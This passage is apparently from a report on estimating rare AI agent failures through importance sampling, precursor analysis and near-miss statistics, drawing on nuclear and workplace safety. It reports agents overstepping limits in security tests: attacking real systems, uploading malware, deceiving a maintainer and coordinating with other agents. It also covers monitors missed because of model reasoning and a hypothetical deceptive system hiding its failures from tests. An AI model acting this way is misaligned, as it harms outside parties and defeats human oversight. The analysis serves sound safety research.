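| Command line | 1 in 2 million | 20% | about 2,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Website | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is half the true probability, but its reported relative error is only 2%. All the observed failures have the same weight, so D appears to be zero and there is no sign of a problem in the data. If the website route were 99 times as likely as the command-line route, the estimate would be 1% of the true probability, with the same reported error.

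The estimator is still unbiased. In about one repetition in 200, the sample would include a failure through the website, and that failure's weight of 1 would push the estimate to about 100 times the true probability. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates on average, but a developer who makes only one estimate will almost certainly get an underestimate.

Reichherzer and colleagues found this problem in tests on longer programs. In one task, the true failure rate was about 1 in 8,000. Importance sampling gave an estimate of 1.3% of that rate, and the upper end of its 95% interval was only 2% of the true rate. The amplified sample contained none of the failing programs found by direct counting. The straight-line estimate was only 31% too high in this task, but it was 12% of the true rate in another task with poor coverage. A developer cannot calculate the coverage beforehand,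 because the calculation requires examples of the real failures.

An importance sampling estimate is still useful as a warning. It cannot be negative and its average is no higher than the true probability, so it reaches 20 times the true probability at most 5% of the time. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower bound with 95% confidence, even if the sample misses some routes to failure. A developer needs an upper bound to show that an agent is safe, but there is no equivalent way to get one from the estimate. The statistical guarantee in SCARCE also limits only overestimates.

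Building several modified agents in different ways would make it less likely that all of them miss the same route. Splitting can also miss a route. If every intermediate event lies on the command-line route, then at the first stage the developer discards runs that are heading for the website.

### Long runs with tools

None of these results comes from an agent that uses tools. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that do not reason before answering, Yang and colleagues used outputs of at most 50 tokens, and Reichherzer and colleagues used short pieces of code. SCARCE came closest to testing long interactions, with jailbreak attempts over five turns. Pernice and Aranguri expect their method to work on longer interactions but did not test this.

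The importance sampling formula still holds when agents use tools. The computer's responses affect the probability of a run, but the probabilities of those responses cancel in p/q if the computer responds in the same way to both agents. Angell and colleagues give a similar formula for conversations with a simulated user.

The length of a run is a bigger problem because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Suppose each token increases the failures' average squared weight by 1% relative to the square of their average weight. The number of failures needed for a given accuracy then grows by a factor of 1.6 over 50 tokens and about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, and an agent's run can be much longer.

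One solution is to modify the agent only for a few decisions, because every other token then has a ratio of 1. Angell and colleagues do this by switching back to the original model partway through an answer. In a long agent run, though, the decision that matters may come hours after the start, and the developer may not know which one it is.

Labelling mistakes also matter more than they do in plain sampling. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and the modified agent fails in 20% of 10,000 runs. The real failures have an average weight of 0.000005, and the 8,000 harmless runs have an average weight of about 1.25. If the judge mistakes one typical harmless run for a failure, the estimate rises to about 126 times the true rate. Angell and colleagues use a language model as the judge and acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

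Splitting may be more practical for agents. It doesn't need token probabilities, and developers can often copy the computer an agent is working on, though not the outside services it has contacted. In the six-stage example, 1,000 copies of the agent could finish all 6,000 runs in about an hour if each run took ten minutes. The developer would still need to understand how the failure happens well enough to choose the stages. Real near misses can help, because the agent has already passed through several stages on the way to disaster.

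## Working out how close a near miss came to disaster

*Precursor analysis* calculates the probability that, given the failures in a near miss, the remaining barriers would have failed too. Engineers developed the method for nuclear power, where there have been too few severe accidents to estimate their rate by counting them.

Suppose the acting agent tries to delete the customer database. A permission limit should block the command. If it doesn't, a monitor should stop the agent, and if that fails too, a separate backup should restore the data. An *event tree* starts with the attempt and splits at each barrier into one branch where the barrier works and one where it fails. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it. If each barrier fails one time in ten, independently of the others, an attempt ends in permanent loss with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

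Suppose the permission limit fails and the monitor stops the agent. The analyst replaces the first 0.1 with 1, because that failure happened, and keeps the other two, so the value of the event is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The analyst still gives the monitor a 10% chance of failure, even though it worked this time, because the value estimates how often an event that starts this way would end badly. If the monitor had also failed and only the backup had saved the data, the value would be 0.1.

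### How the nuclear regulator scores an event

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. Power companies must report certain abnormal events, and a first screening eliminates about 85% of the reports, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). For events that also pass a second review, an analyst changes a computer model of the plant to match what went wrong and calculates the chance of damage to the reactor's core, which is the disaster the programme considers. The calculation includes the chance that the crew could have repaired something in time.

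When an event is an emergency, its value is the probability of core damage given that the emergency has happened. In 1996, for example, an electrical fault during a storm cut off outside power to the Catawba nuclear plant, and operators needed almost two and a half hours to connect one of the emergency generators. The probability of core damage in that event was 1 in 500.

Other events are hidden weaknesses, such as a pump that would not have worked if needed. Their value is the increase in the probability of core damage over the whole time the weakness existed. The NRC's results for 2024 include a generator at the FitzPatrick plant with an oil leak from a failed gasket, a weakness listed as lasting 195 days.

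An event counts as a precursor if its value is at least one in a million, and as a *significant* precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. For emergencies the threshold can be higher, which excludes ordinary shutdowns where all the safety equipment worked.

The Davis-Besse plant had a significant precursor in 2002. Inspectors found damage to the top of the reactor vessel and cracks in the nozzles that pass through it. Nothing had burst, but if it had, cooling water would have escaped, and pumps would have had to replace it and later recirculate the spilled water from a sump. Debris could have clogged the sump, and a design fault could have damaged the high-pressure pumps during recirculation. The NRC put the combined value of these weaknesses at 0.006, or about 1 in 170.

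The combination of weaknesses matters more than any single weakness. In an example with invented numbers, a 2% chance that the vessel gives way and a 30% chance that recirculation then fails would give the same combined probability of 0.006. If the sump were clean and the pumps sound, recirculation might fail only once in 1,000 times, and the combined probability for the same damaged vessel would be 1 in 50,000. A separate NRC process usually judges each of a company's mistakes individually, so it can miss such combinations.

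Overlapping weaknesses matter just as much for agents. Suppose a company discovers that its agent had no permission limit and no working backup for 30 days, and that the monitor was also down for five of them. The agent makes about 27 runs a day, one run in 10,000 tries to delete the database, and the monitor misses one attempt in ten when it is working. The chance of a permanent loss was about 0.7% over the 25 days with a monitor and about 1.4% over the five days without one. The company would not have found that those five days carried two thirds of the risk if it had reviewed the monitor outage separately from the other faults.

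### From single events to a yearly rate

The NRC estimates how often core damage occurs by adding up the values of all the events in a year and dividing by the number of reactor-years. *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* (Reyes, 2005) calls the result an index. With about 100 reactors in operation, Davis-Besse alone would add 0.006/100, or 6 in 100,000, to the index for 2002.

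Between 1993 and 2004, the average index was the same order of magnitude as the core damage rates that plant models predicted. This agreement is a weaker check on the plant models than it seems, because the event values come from similar models. The events provide independent evidence of how often equipment fails, but not of what would have happened next.

A few events make up most of the total. In a version of the index that counts each weakness in every year it existed, seven of the 163 events contributed 74% of the estimated risk over the 12 years. An analyst who studied a random tenth of the events would have about a 47% chance of missing all seven. For the same reason, a company with only a handful of near misses would get a very unstable estimate. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes that the programme's main aim has always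 been to estimate the risk from all operating plants together, not from individual ones.

The sum leaves out some risks, because it excludes events below the threshold and the 2005 models did not explicitly cover fires, floods and other external events. About 26% of the precursors also involved a starting event or type of failure that the plant's own risk study had not explicitly modelled. An event tree drawn in advance can therefore be badly incomplete, even when engineers know the reactor's design in detail. The tree would probably be less complete still for an agent that can combine tools in new ways.

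Double counting biases the sum in the opposite direction. The risk analyst Vicki Bier studied the statistics of precursor-based estimates in the 1990s. The three barriers above show the problem. Suppose the agent tries to delete the database 1,000 times and the company checks all three barriers each time. The expected number of permanent losses is 1.

| Barriers that failed | Expected number of events | Value of each | Total |
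|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 243 | 0.01 | 2.43 |
| Exactly two | 27 | 0.1 | 2.70 |

The near misses add up to 5.1, about five times the correct number, because the same possible loss is counted twice, once when the permission limit fails and the monitor might have failed too, and again when the monitor fails and the permission limit might have. The analyst can avoid this by always counting failures of the same barrier. About 100 attempts get past the permission limit, and each adds 0.01, so counting only those gives a total of 1.

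That total has a relative error of about 10% because it is based on 100 events, whereas a count of actual losses would have an error of about 100%. But the 10% assumes that 0.01 is the right value. If the other two barriers fail together more often than the analyst thinks, 0.01 is too low for every event, and collecting more events will not correct it.

Trends in near misses can also be misleading. From 1993 to 2004, precursors with values below 1 in 100,000 became more common, while those between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 became rarer. Reyes attributes the increase in the milder precursors to a large power cut in 2003 and to the NRC's decision to analyse more kinds of event. An AI developer that improves its monitoring should likewise expect to find more near misses, even if its agents have become safer.

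### Barriers that fail together

Suppose each of the three barriers still fails one time in ten, but in 2% of attempts a single cause defeats all of them. For example, the agent may have obtained an administrator account that controls the permissions, the monitor and the backup. In the other 98% of attempts, each barrier must fail independently about 8.2% of the time to keep its overall failure rate at 10%. The chance that all three fail is then

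0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

That is about 20 times the 0.001 for independent barriers. The values of near misses change too.

| Near miss | Value if barriers are independent | Value with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limit failed | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Permission limit and monitor failed | 0.1 | 0.77 |

A fourth barrier would reduce the independent risk from 0.1% to 0.01%. If the same cause could defeat the fourth barrier too, the risk would fall only from 2.05% to 2.00%.

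Testing the barriers separately cannot reveal the common cause, since each one fails 10% of the time with or without it. The company would have to test them together. Even then, it would have about a 13% chance of never seeing all three fail at once in 100 tests.

Much of the nuclear total comes from common causes, meaning single problems that can disable several pieces of safety equipment at once. At Point Beach, a design fault could have disabled all the auxiliary pumps that supply water to the steam generators. At D.C. Cook, a burst pipe could have damaged safety equipment in several places. Two reactors were affected at each plant, with each counted as a separate precursor, and the four precursors made up 47% of the 12-year index. The weaknesses had existed since construction, but nobody discovered them until 1999 and 2001.

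For agents, the best evidence that barriers can fail together comes from Anthropic's most serious incident. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor missed the incident because of that reasoning. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the reasoning was included, but about 50% when it wasn't. The same false conclusion weakened both the model's own restraint and the monitor, which should have been two separate barriers.

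### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published an unusually detailed account of a near miss. In July 2026 it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

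Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. But this average combines seven models that behaved very differently.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had given Mythos 5 twice as many runs, the average would have been higher without any change in the models.

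The figure is also not a failure rate for products, because AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, and the task was to break into systems. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat going beyond the task as the only way to succeed, but some agents went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. As with Anthropic's simulations, a rate for ordinary use would depend on how often such conditions arise, and on how much the filters would help.

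AISI also listed 19 unauthorised actions, but the run is the better unit to count because most of the actions belonged to one continuous effort by one agent. An agent that decides to deceive a maintainer may take five steps to do it, and counting each step as a failure would make one decision look like strong evidence. Dividing 19 by 122 would also nearly double the apparent rate, to 16%.

Even the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. Nobody has measured the real correlation between runs, but if it were 0.05 for every pair, the 122 runs would provide about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 2% to 30%.

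Precursor analysis of the worst case starts with the barriers that were missing or had failed. The developers' filters were off, and the agent had open internet access and did not restrain itself. AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour, but the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July and the malicious code had already reached the maintainer. A person's refusal kept the code out of the project. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

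The value of the event therefore depends mainly on how often a maintainer would approve such code. If the chance is 5%, and half of all approved code would reach users before anyone removed it, the value is 2.5%. If the agent had gone on to approach 20 maintainers, each with an independent 5% chance of approving, there would have been a 64% chance that at least one approved, and the value would be at least 32%. A careful person is a much weaker barrier against an agent that can keep asking than against a single attempt. These percentages are invented, and researchers would need experiments with human reviewers to replace them.

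### Rerunning an agent from the point where it stopped

*Resampling* is a more direct method for barriers inside the agent, such as its willingness to stop. Investigators restart the model many times from a chosen point in a recorded run and count how often it goes on to do harm. This resembles splitting, except that the saved state comes from a real event.

Anthropic used resampling to study three of the four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests. All four did some real harm, so they were near misses only of worse outcomes. Knowing what ended each incident helps in judging how much worse it could have been.

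| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Uploaded malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session ran out of time |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target; in the most aggressive run, took user data and deleted an account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
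| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated outside system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside system and read one person's private information | The model used up its token allowance |

Only the research model stopped because it recognised that it should. In the other cases, a time limit, a token limit or a failure on the victim's side ended the run. Mythos 5 uploaded its software to the public repository, which removed it in less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new software in isolation to check it, which also limited the damage.

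Anthropic reran the research model from the point where it had recognised the real company, for up to ten actions each time. The model stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns. Anthropic does not state how many reruns it made, but the original outcome was lucky whether it made 200 (a 95% interval of about 3% to 10%) or 1,000 (about 4% to 7%).

It is less clear what would have happened after those ten actions. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. If instead the same few lines of reasoning always led it to stop and the others never did, the chance would stay at 5.5% however long it ran. Anthropic raises both possibilities and does not know which is closer to the truth. The difference greatly affects severity, because it determines whether the agent takes ten more harmful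 actions or a thousand. Longer reruns could help show which possibility is closer.

The result of resampling also depends on where the reruns start. In another experiment, the researchers told the research model that it could quit without penalty if a fault made the task impossible. In reruns that started when its original target went offline, it always quit within four turns. In reruns that started later, while it was considering whether the internet it had reached was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. Mythos 5 showed a similar pattern when the researchers reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

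The estimate of how close a near miss came to disaster depends on where the analysis starts. Starting just before the harm would have occurred makes almost any event look like a disaster, while starting at the beginning of the task makes most look harmless. An investigator who chooses the starting point after seeing the results could get nearly any answer. Investigators would do better to set a rule beforehand, such as always starting where the first barrier failed, and to use it for every event counted in a rate.

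In the fourth incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a configuration error had broken the option to quit. It tried to give up seven more times. Anthropic has not yet resampled this incident, but the other model's results suggest that a working way to quit might have prevented it.

Researchers also edit the record to find out why an agent acted as it did, but the edits can change its behaviour in unintended ways. Anthropic's research model always stopped when its next piece of reasoning was made to begin with a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped when the statement called the internet simulated. But a neutral opening also raised how often it stopped, from 5.5% to 14%. Unless that difference is due to chance, part of the effect may come from inserting any text at all. Rates from the unedited record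 are therefore the right ones for a risk estimate.

The other serious problem is that the rerun takes place in an imitation of the original world. In the longer reruns, a Claude model made up the responses of the outside computers. An agent that notices something artificial may conclude that its actions are harmless, which was the mistake behind two of the incidents. The reruns also start from a record of the agent's earlier conduct, so the agent may take some harmful actions only because it is continuing what it finds there. Language models judged most of the results, and Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates, but an event tree needs the absolute rates.

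Resampling also covers only the agent's part of the event. The full value is

P(agent goes on) × P(remaining barriers fail, given that it goes on)

The second factor should be measured on the reruns in which the agent went on, because a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. A monitor's average success rate on other runs could be much higher than its rate on these.

### What a record has to contain

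Anthropic could do these experiments because it still had the models and complete transcripts. On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance that could make such records more common. Its ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

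The guidance defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent, without being told to by its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The examples extend beyond computer security to unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders.

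Two differences from the nuclear definition matter for estimating risk. The NRC measures how close an event came to a particular disaster, whereas a control incident requires only that the agent broke a significant limit. AISI's worst case would count as a full incident under the guidance, though it was only a near miss for the open-source project's users. Unlike the NRC, the guidance also sets no probability at which an event starts to count, so two companies could keep very different lists of incidents.

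An investigator who wants to know whether the model itself went wrong can reasonably leave out actions that an attacker caused. But a company estimating its total losses has to include them, since attacks can account for most of the worst cases, as they did in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation. It may also be hard to decide which actions an attacker caused. Some of AISI's agents followed instructions that another agent had left for them, and it isn't obvious whether that agent should count as an attacker.

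The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance asks organisations to preserve models and their environments as far as an investigation needs them. Without both, investigators cannot rerun the agent from the point where it stopped. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises an analysis sponsored by a security company, adds that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, trustworthy timestamps and a record of actions that the system refused. Investigators can use the refused actions to see which barriers held, and the timestamps to see whether two weaknesses overlapped, which accounted for most of the difference in the example of the missing backup and the broken monitor.

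Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a standard incident record that organisations and countries could share. It would cover the agent's task and tools, what the agent did or tried to do, the evidence, how the event was detected and contained, the effects on others and the conditions for restarting. It would also separate what the agent did from theories about what it intended. That is close to what an event tree requires, but the analyst also needs to know which barriers were present and never tested. For example, an unused backup may have been sound or empty, and the estimated chance that the near miss would have become a disaster could differ tenfold between the two.

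The proposed record also lacks the number of comparable runs. AISI's ten runs can be turned into a rate, though a limited one, because AISI reported the other 112. US reactors must report their events, and the NRC knows how many reactors are operating. Under the new guidance, companies share near misses only if they choose to, so the collected reports would give an incomplete count of near misses and no count of runs.

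## When small failures do not predict large ones

Precursor analysis traces each near miss towards one particular disaster. Many companies skip that step and count small accidents, expecting that fewer of them will mean fewer large ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that out of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety managers usually draw these numbers as a triangle and claim that the ratio is stable, so halving the small accidents would halve the large ones. They also claim that small and large accidents have the same causes.

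### What Heinrich counted

Heinrich's files are lost, so nobody can check the numbers. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) compared the four editions of the book and found that the description of the 330 accidents kept changing. In the first edition they all had the same cause. In the second they were "of the same kind", and in the third they also involved the same person. Heinrich explained none of these changes and mentioned no new data. In the fourth edition, he put the number of cases at over 5,000. At his ratio, more than 4,500 of those would have been accidents that hurt nobody, although he wrote in the book that few records of such accidents existed.

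The ratio also can't apply to every kind of accident. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who falls from the tenth floor. By Heinrich's numbers, the worker would have a 10 in 11 chance of escaping injury.

Heinrich counted any injury reported to an insurer or the state as a "major injury", and most of these were not deaths, fractures or lost limbs. Even a correct ratio would therefore cover only the lower part of the severity curve. Using it to predict deaths is like using an agent's $20 and $1,000 mistakes to predict a $1 million loss.

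### Whether the ratio is stable

Later studies found different ratios. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) lists several, including 10 minor injuries per major injury in a 1969 study and 19 in a 1972 study. British figures from the 1990s show 126 no-injury accidents per reportable injury in oil production and 3,569 in construction. The ratio also changes over time. In British surveys, minor injuries per major injury rose from 7 in 1990 to 13 in 1995–96. Some of this variation comes from different definitions of "minor" and "major".

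According to *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015), most countries' accident statistics form a pyramid. This shape shows only that severe accidents are rarer than mild ones. Thin-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions of severity both produce it, so it is not evidence that the ratio of severe to mild accidents is stable.

Insurance data are a better test because they show what happened when small accidents became less common. Between 1999 and 2003, American workers' compensation claims fell in every size class that Manuele reports, but the percentage drop was about five times larger for claims below $2,000 than for claims above $50,000. Anderson and Denkl reported in 2010 that deaths in the oil and gas industry had not fallen for five to eight years, while minor accidents had continued to fall substantially.

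A low rate of nonfatal accidents can even accompany a high rate of fatal ones. RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012) found this pattern among construction workers across US states. Underreporting may be part of the explanation. States with few recorded injuries tended to pay lower compensation, and the trade magazine Safety+Health notes that better benefits give workers a reason to report injuries. Deaths are much harder to leave out of the statistics. A low count of small accidents may therefore reflect missing reports, and a company can have the same problem if its staff have little reason to report an agent's mistakes.

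The best evidence in Heinrich's favour comes from American mines. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether accidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. The table shows how much each additional accident multiplied the odds of at least one death the next year.

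| Accident in the previous year | Each kind considered alone | Allowing for hours worked and the other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Large mines have more accidents of every kind, which explains much of the difference between the columns. A company would make the same error if it compared agents by total mistakes and ignored how much each agent is used.

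Yorio and Moore calculate that about 83 events without injury have the same effect as one disabling injury. But odds ratios multiply, so the first column implies about 25, and the second column implies 16. They found no fixed ratio and conclude that reducing small accidents should reduce deaths by an unknown proportion. The data don't fully support that conclusion, because a badly run mine could have more small accidents and more deaths for separate reasons. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a follow-up on American mines, again found that less severe accidents can predict deaths in the following year, with important caveats.

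Injuries that led to lost or restricted workdays were by far the most common accidents, with almost 100,000 cases, but they did not clearly predict deaths once Yorio and Moore allowed for hours worked and other accidents. Events without injury did predict deaths. About 75% of these were falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face, which could have killed anyone standing underneath. Yorio and Moore suggest that these events share causes with fatal accidents, though they call this explanation speculative.

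### Whether small and large accidents share causes

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Operators had overfilled a tower while restarting part of the plant, and flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and caught fire. The US Chemical Safety Board found that managers had used a low and falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe. That rate mostly measures accidents such as slips and cuts, and preventing those does not stop a tower from overflowing.

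The board counted eight serious releases of flammable vapour between 1994 and 2004 from the stack that was also the source of the disaster. These releases were warnings, but they barely affected the injury rate because they hurt few people or none.

Research has had mixed results on whether more and less serious events have the same causes. Yorio and Moore cite a study by Saloniemi and Oksanen that found different causes for fatal and non-fatal accidents, and one by Wright and van der Schaaf that found similar causes for accidents and near misses on British railways. Both findings can be right if the answer depends on the kind of accident.

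The best defence of the safety triangle is that it can hold within one type of hazard. Linda Bellamy, a safety researcher, argued in 2015 that studying smaller accidents can help prevent major ones if both involve the same type of hazard. Dunlop describes a similar proposal by Andrew Hale of Delft University of Technology in *Beyond the safety triangle*. Hale rejects the claim that minor and major accidents have the same causes, and would concentrate on incidents that could have become major. Even Manuele accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when they involve a lot of energy, such as contact with electricity. For an AI agent, the equivalent of high energy is probably access to money, passwords or commands that delete data.

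### When the inference works

Small failures help to predict severe ones if both come from the same process. They must start in the same way, and something that varies from case to case, such as whether anyone is standing under the rock, must determine how bad the result is. For several kinds of failure,

expected severe failures = sum over kinds of (number of failures × chance that one becomes severe)

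Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 mistakes a year, of three kinds.

| Kind of mistake | Number a year | Chance that one costs $1 million | Expected $1 million losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly worded email | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong payment | 90 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.009 |
| Wrong database command | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |

If the company prevents 90% of the bad emails, its total number of mistakes falls by 81%, but the risk of a million-dollar loss doesn't change. If it prevents half of the wrong database commands instead, the total falls by only 0.5%, but the risk falls by 46%. The triangle's ratio changes in both cases, even though the chance that any particular mistake becomes severe stays the same.

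That chance can also change, for example when an agent gains access to the backups, so the process that produces both small and large failures has to be stable as well.

### Three ways to check for a shared process

Investigators can start with each severe failure or near miss and look for smaller failures that began with the same mistake in similar circumstances. The categories of mistake must be narrow. According to figures Manuele cites, unsafe acts played a part in 93% of non-fatal injuries and 97% of fatal ones in Pennsylvania in 1953. But "unsafe act" covers almost anything a worker could do wrong, so the similar percentages don't show that fatal and non-fatal injuries share causes. For agents, a category like "the model misunderstood its instructions" would be just as uninformative.

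Records also need enough detail to show what caused a failure. Manuele examined more than 1,700 workplace investigation reports and found the information on causes inadequate in about 80% of them. Records of agent failures can be more detailed because a company can keep the full transcript of every run. But the reasoning in a transcript can be wrong, as it was when Mythos 5 mistook a real company's systems for a simulation.

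A company can also check whether the ratio of small to severe failures holds across sites or model versions. If one version had 200 small failures and 4 severe ones, a version with 100 small failures should have about 2 severe ones. But severe failures are so rare that the ratio can change by chance. If the second version also had 4, the ratio would have halved, but there is a 14% chance of seeing 4 or more when the true average is 2. The check is more useful for moderately severe failures, such as losses above $10,000, because they happen more often. Companies would have to compare versions with similar permissions, or the ratio might change for reasons unrelated to the model.

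The most convincing check is whether a fix for small failures also removes severe ones. The insurance data are a rough version of this test, since claims of all sizes fell but large ones fell much less. Similarly, the reforms after Three Mile Island seemed to prevent moderate nuclear accidents but not extreme ones. An AI developer could run a cleaner test by training a model to make fewer small mistakes and then putting the old and new versions through the same simulated emergency. Detecting a fall in severe actions from 20% to 10% of runs would take about 200 runs of each version. A simulation can produce severe actions that often, but the result would apply only to situations like the simulated one.

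If any of these checks fails, that is a good reason to stop using small failures to predict large ones. Passing all three is weaker evidence that the prediction is sound, because the checks can only test failures that have already happened or that someone has thought to simulate.

### Failures that a system chooses

Small and large failures could have no shared process at all if an AI system caused harm on purpose. The Alignment Research Center imagines an AI engineering assistant that must never propose something like a doomsday device. The assistant would be very unlikely to propose one by accident, because it would have to get many details right at once. In one illustration, an action is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 separate respects. If each had an independent 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10^40.

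A system that wanted to build the device would get all the details right together. If it decided to do so in one project out of a million, its rate of catastrophe would be 10^34 times the accidental rate. If the developer then made the assistant more careful, so that each accidental error became ten times rarer, the accidental rate would fall to 1 in 10^60, but the deliberate rate would stay at one in a million. Developers could therefore learn almost nothing about the danger from ordinary mistakes. Such a system could also keep its failures too rare for tests to catch.

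The Alignment Research Center finds the size of this gap encouraging. It concludes that a developer could tell a deceptive system from a harmless one by finding that the system might choose to cause a catastrophe under some conditions, without accurately estimating how often accidents happen.

This argument is about a hypothetical system and does not cover simple harms such as deleting a database. Some cases also fall between an accident and a wish to do harm, as when an agent knowingly breaks rules to complete its task or get a better score. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of cheating on a test, and when Anthropic simulated it, the only model that attacked was a variant trained in settings that encouraged cheating.

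Cheating and attacks may therefore come from the same process, even if typing errors do not. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one incident and one specially trained model. Still, a developer worried about deliberate harm would do better to count small, knowing rule violations than to count all mistakes.

### How people read a near miss

Even when small failures contain a warning, people may misread it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, and only the outcome differed. The mission succeeded, failed, or had a serious problem that did no harm because of luck. People rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and clearly above the one whose mission failed.

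In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather or wait. Everyone had the same information about the chance of damage, but those who learned that earlier drives had got through similar weather unharmed were more willing to take the risk. Because the chance was fixed, past luck was no reason to expect a better result. Outside a laboratory the chance is usually unknown, so people can reasonably learn something from having survived, but it is a mistake to consider only the fact that they survived.

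Suppose a company expects its agents to attempt a dangerous deletion once a year and thinks its permission limit fails one time in ten. The agents then make five attempts in a year, and the limit blocks them all. If the company gives its original estimate the same weight as ten tests with one failure, it now has the equivalent of one failure in 15, so its estimate of the limit's failure rate falls from 10% to about 7%. But if it now expects five attempts a year, the expected number of successful deletions rises from 0.1 to 0.33 a year.

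*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) describes how a whole organisation can get used to warnings. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members, after hot gas escaped through a booster joint that rubber O-rings were meant to seal. The design did not allow for any damage to the O-rings, but engineers had found damage on earlier flights. Each time, they analysed it, judged that enough safety margin remained and accepted it, so similar damage on the next flight seemed normal. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*, and argues that most of the people involved were following the rules.

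The record did contain a warning. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the weather was too cold, but they discussed mainly the flights with damage, which had occurred in both cool and warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all the flights and found that the O-rings had suffered damage on all four flights below 65°F, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones. The morning of the launch was far colder than that of any previous launch. Seeing the pattern required including the flights without damage, and interpreting an agent's failures likewise requires a count of its harmless runs.

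*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) recommends that organisations with very few events to learn from study each one in more detail, use several observers who interpret it differently, and consider what nearly happened and what could have happened. An airline would have to wait a long time to learn about collisions from collisions alone. Event trees and reruns of an agent from a saved point are systematic ways to examine what could have happened.

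March and colleagues recognise that a near miss is ambiguous, because avoiding a collision is evidence both that collisions are a danger and that pilots can avoid them. They also distinguish shared interpretations from correct ones. NASA's engineers and managers had largely agreed that some O-ring damage was acceptable. Studying a few events in detail is therefore most useful for finding ways a disaster could happen, but estimating how often it will happen still requires counting runs.

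### Accidents that come from combinations

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any record of individual failures could reveal the worst accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that two features make some accidents inevitable. One is *interactive complexity*, meaning that failures in different parts can combine in ways nobody foresaw. The other is *tight coupling*, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. A system with 100 parts has 161,700 possible groups of three, and complete records of how often each part fails would not show which groups are dangerous.

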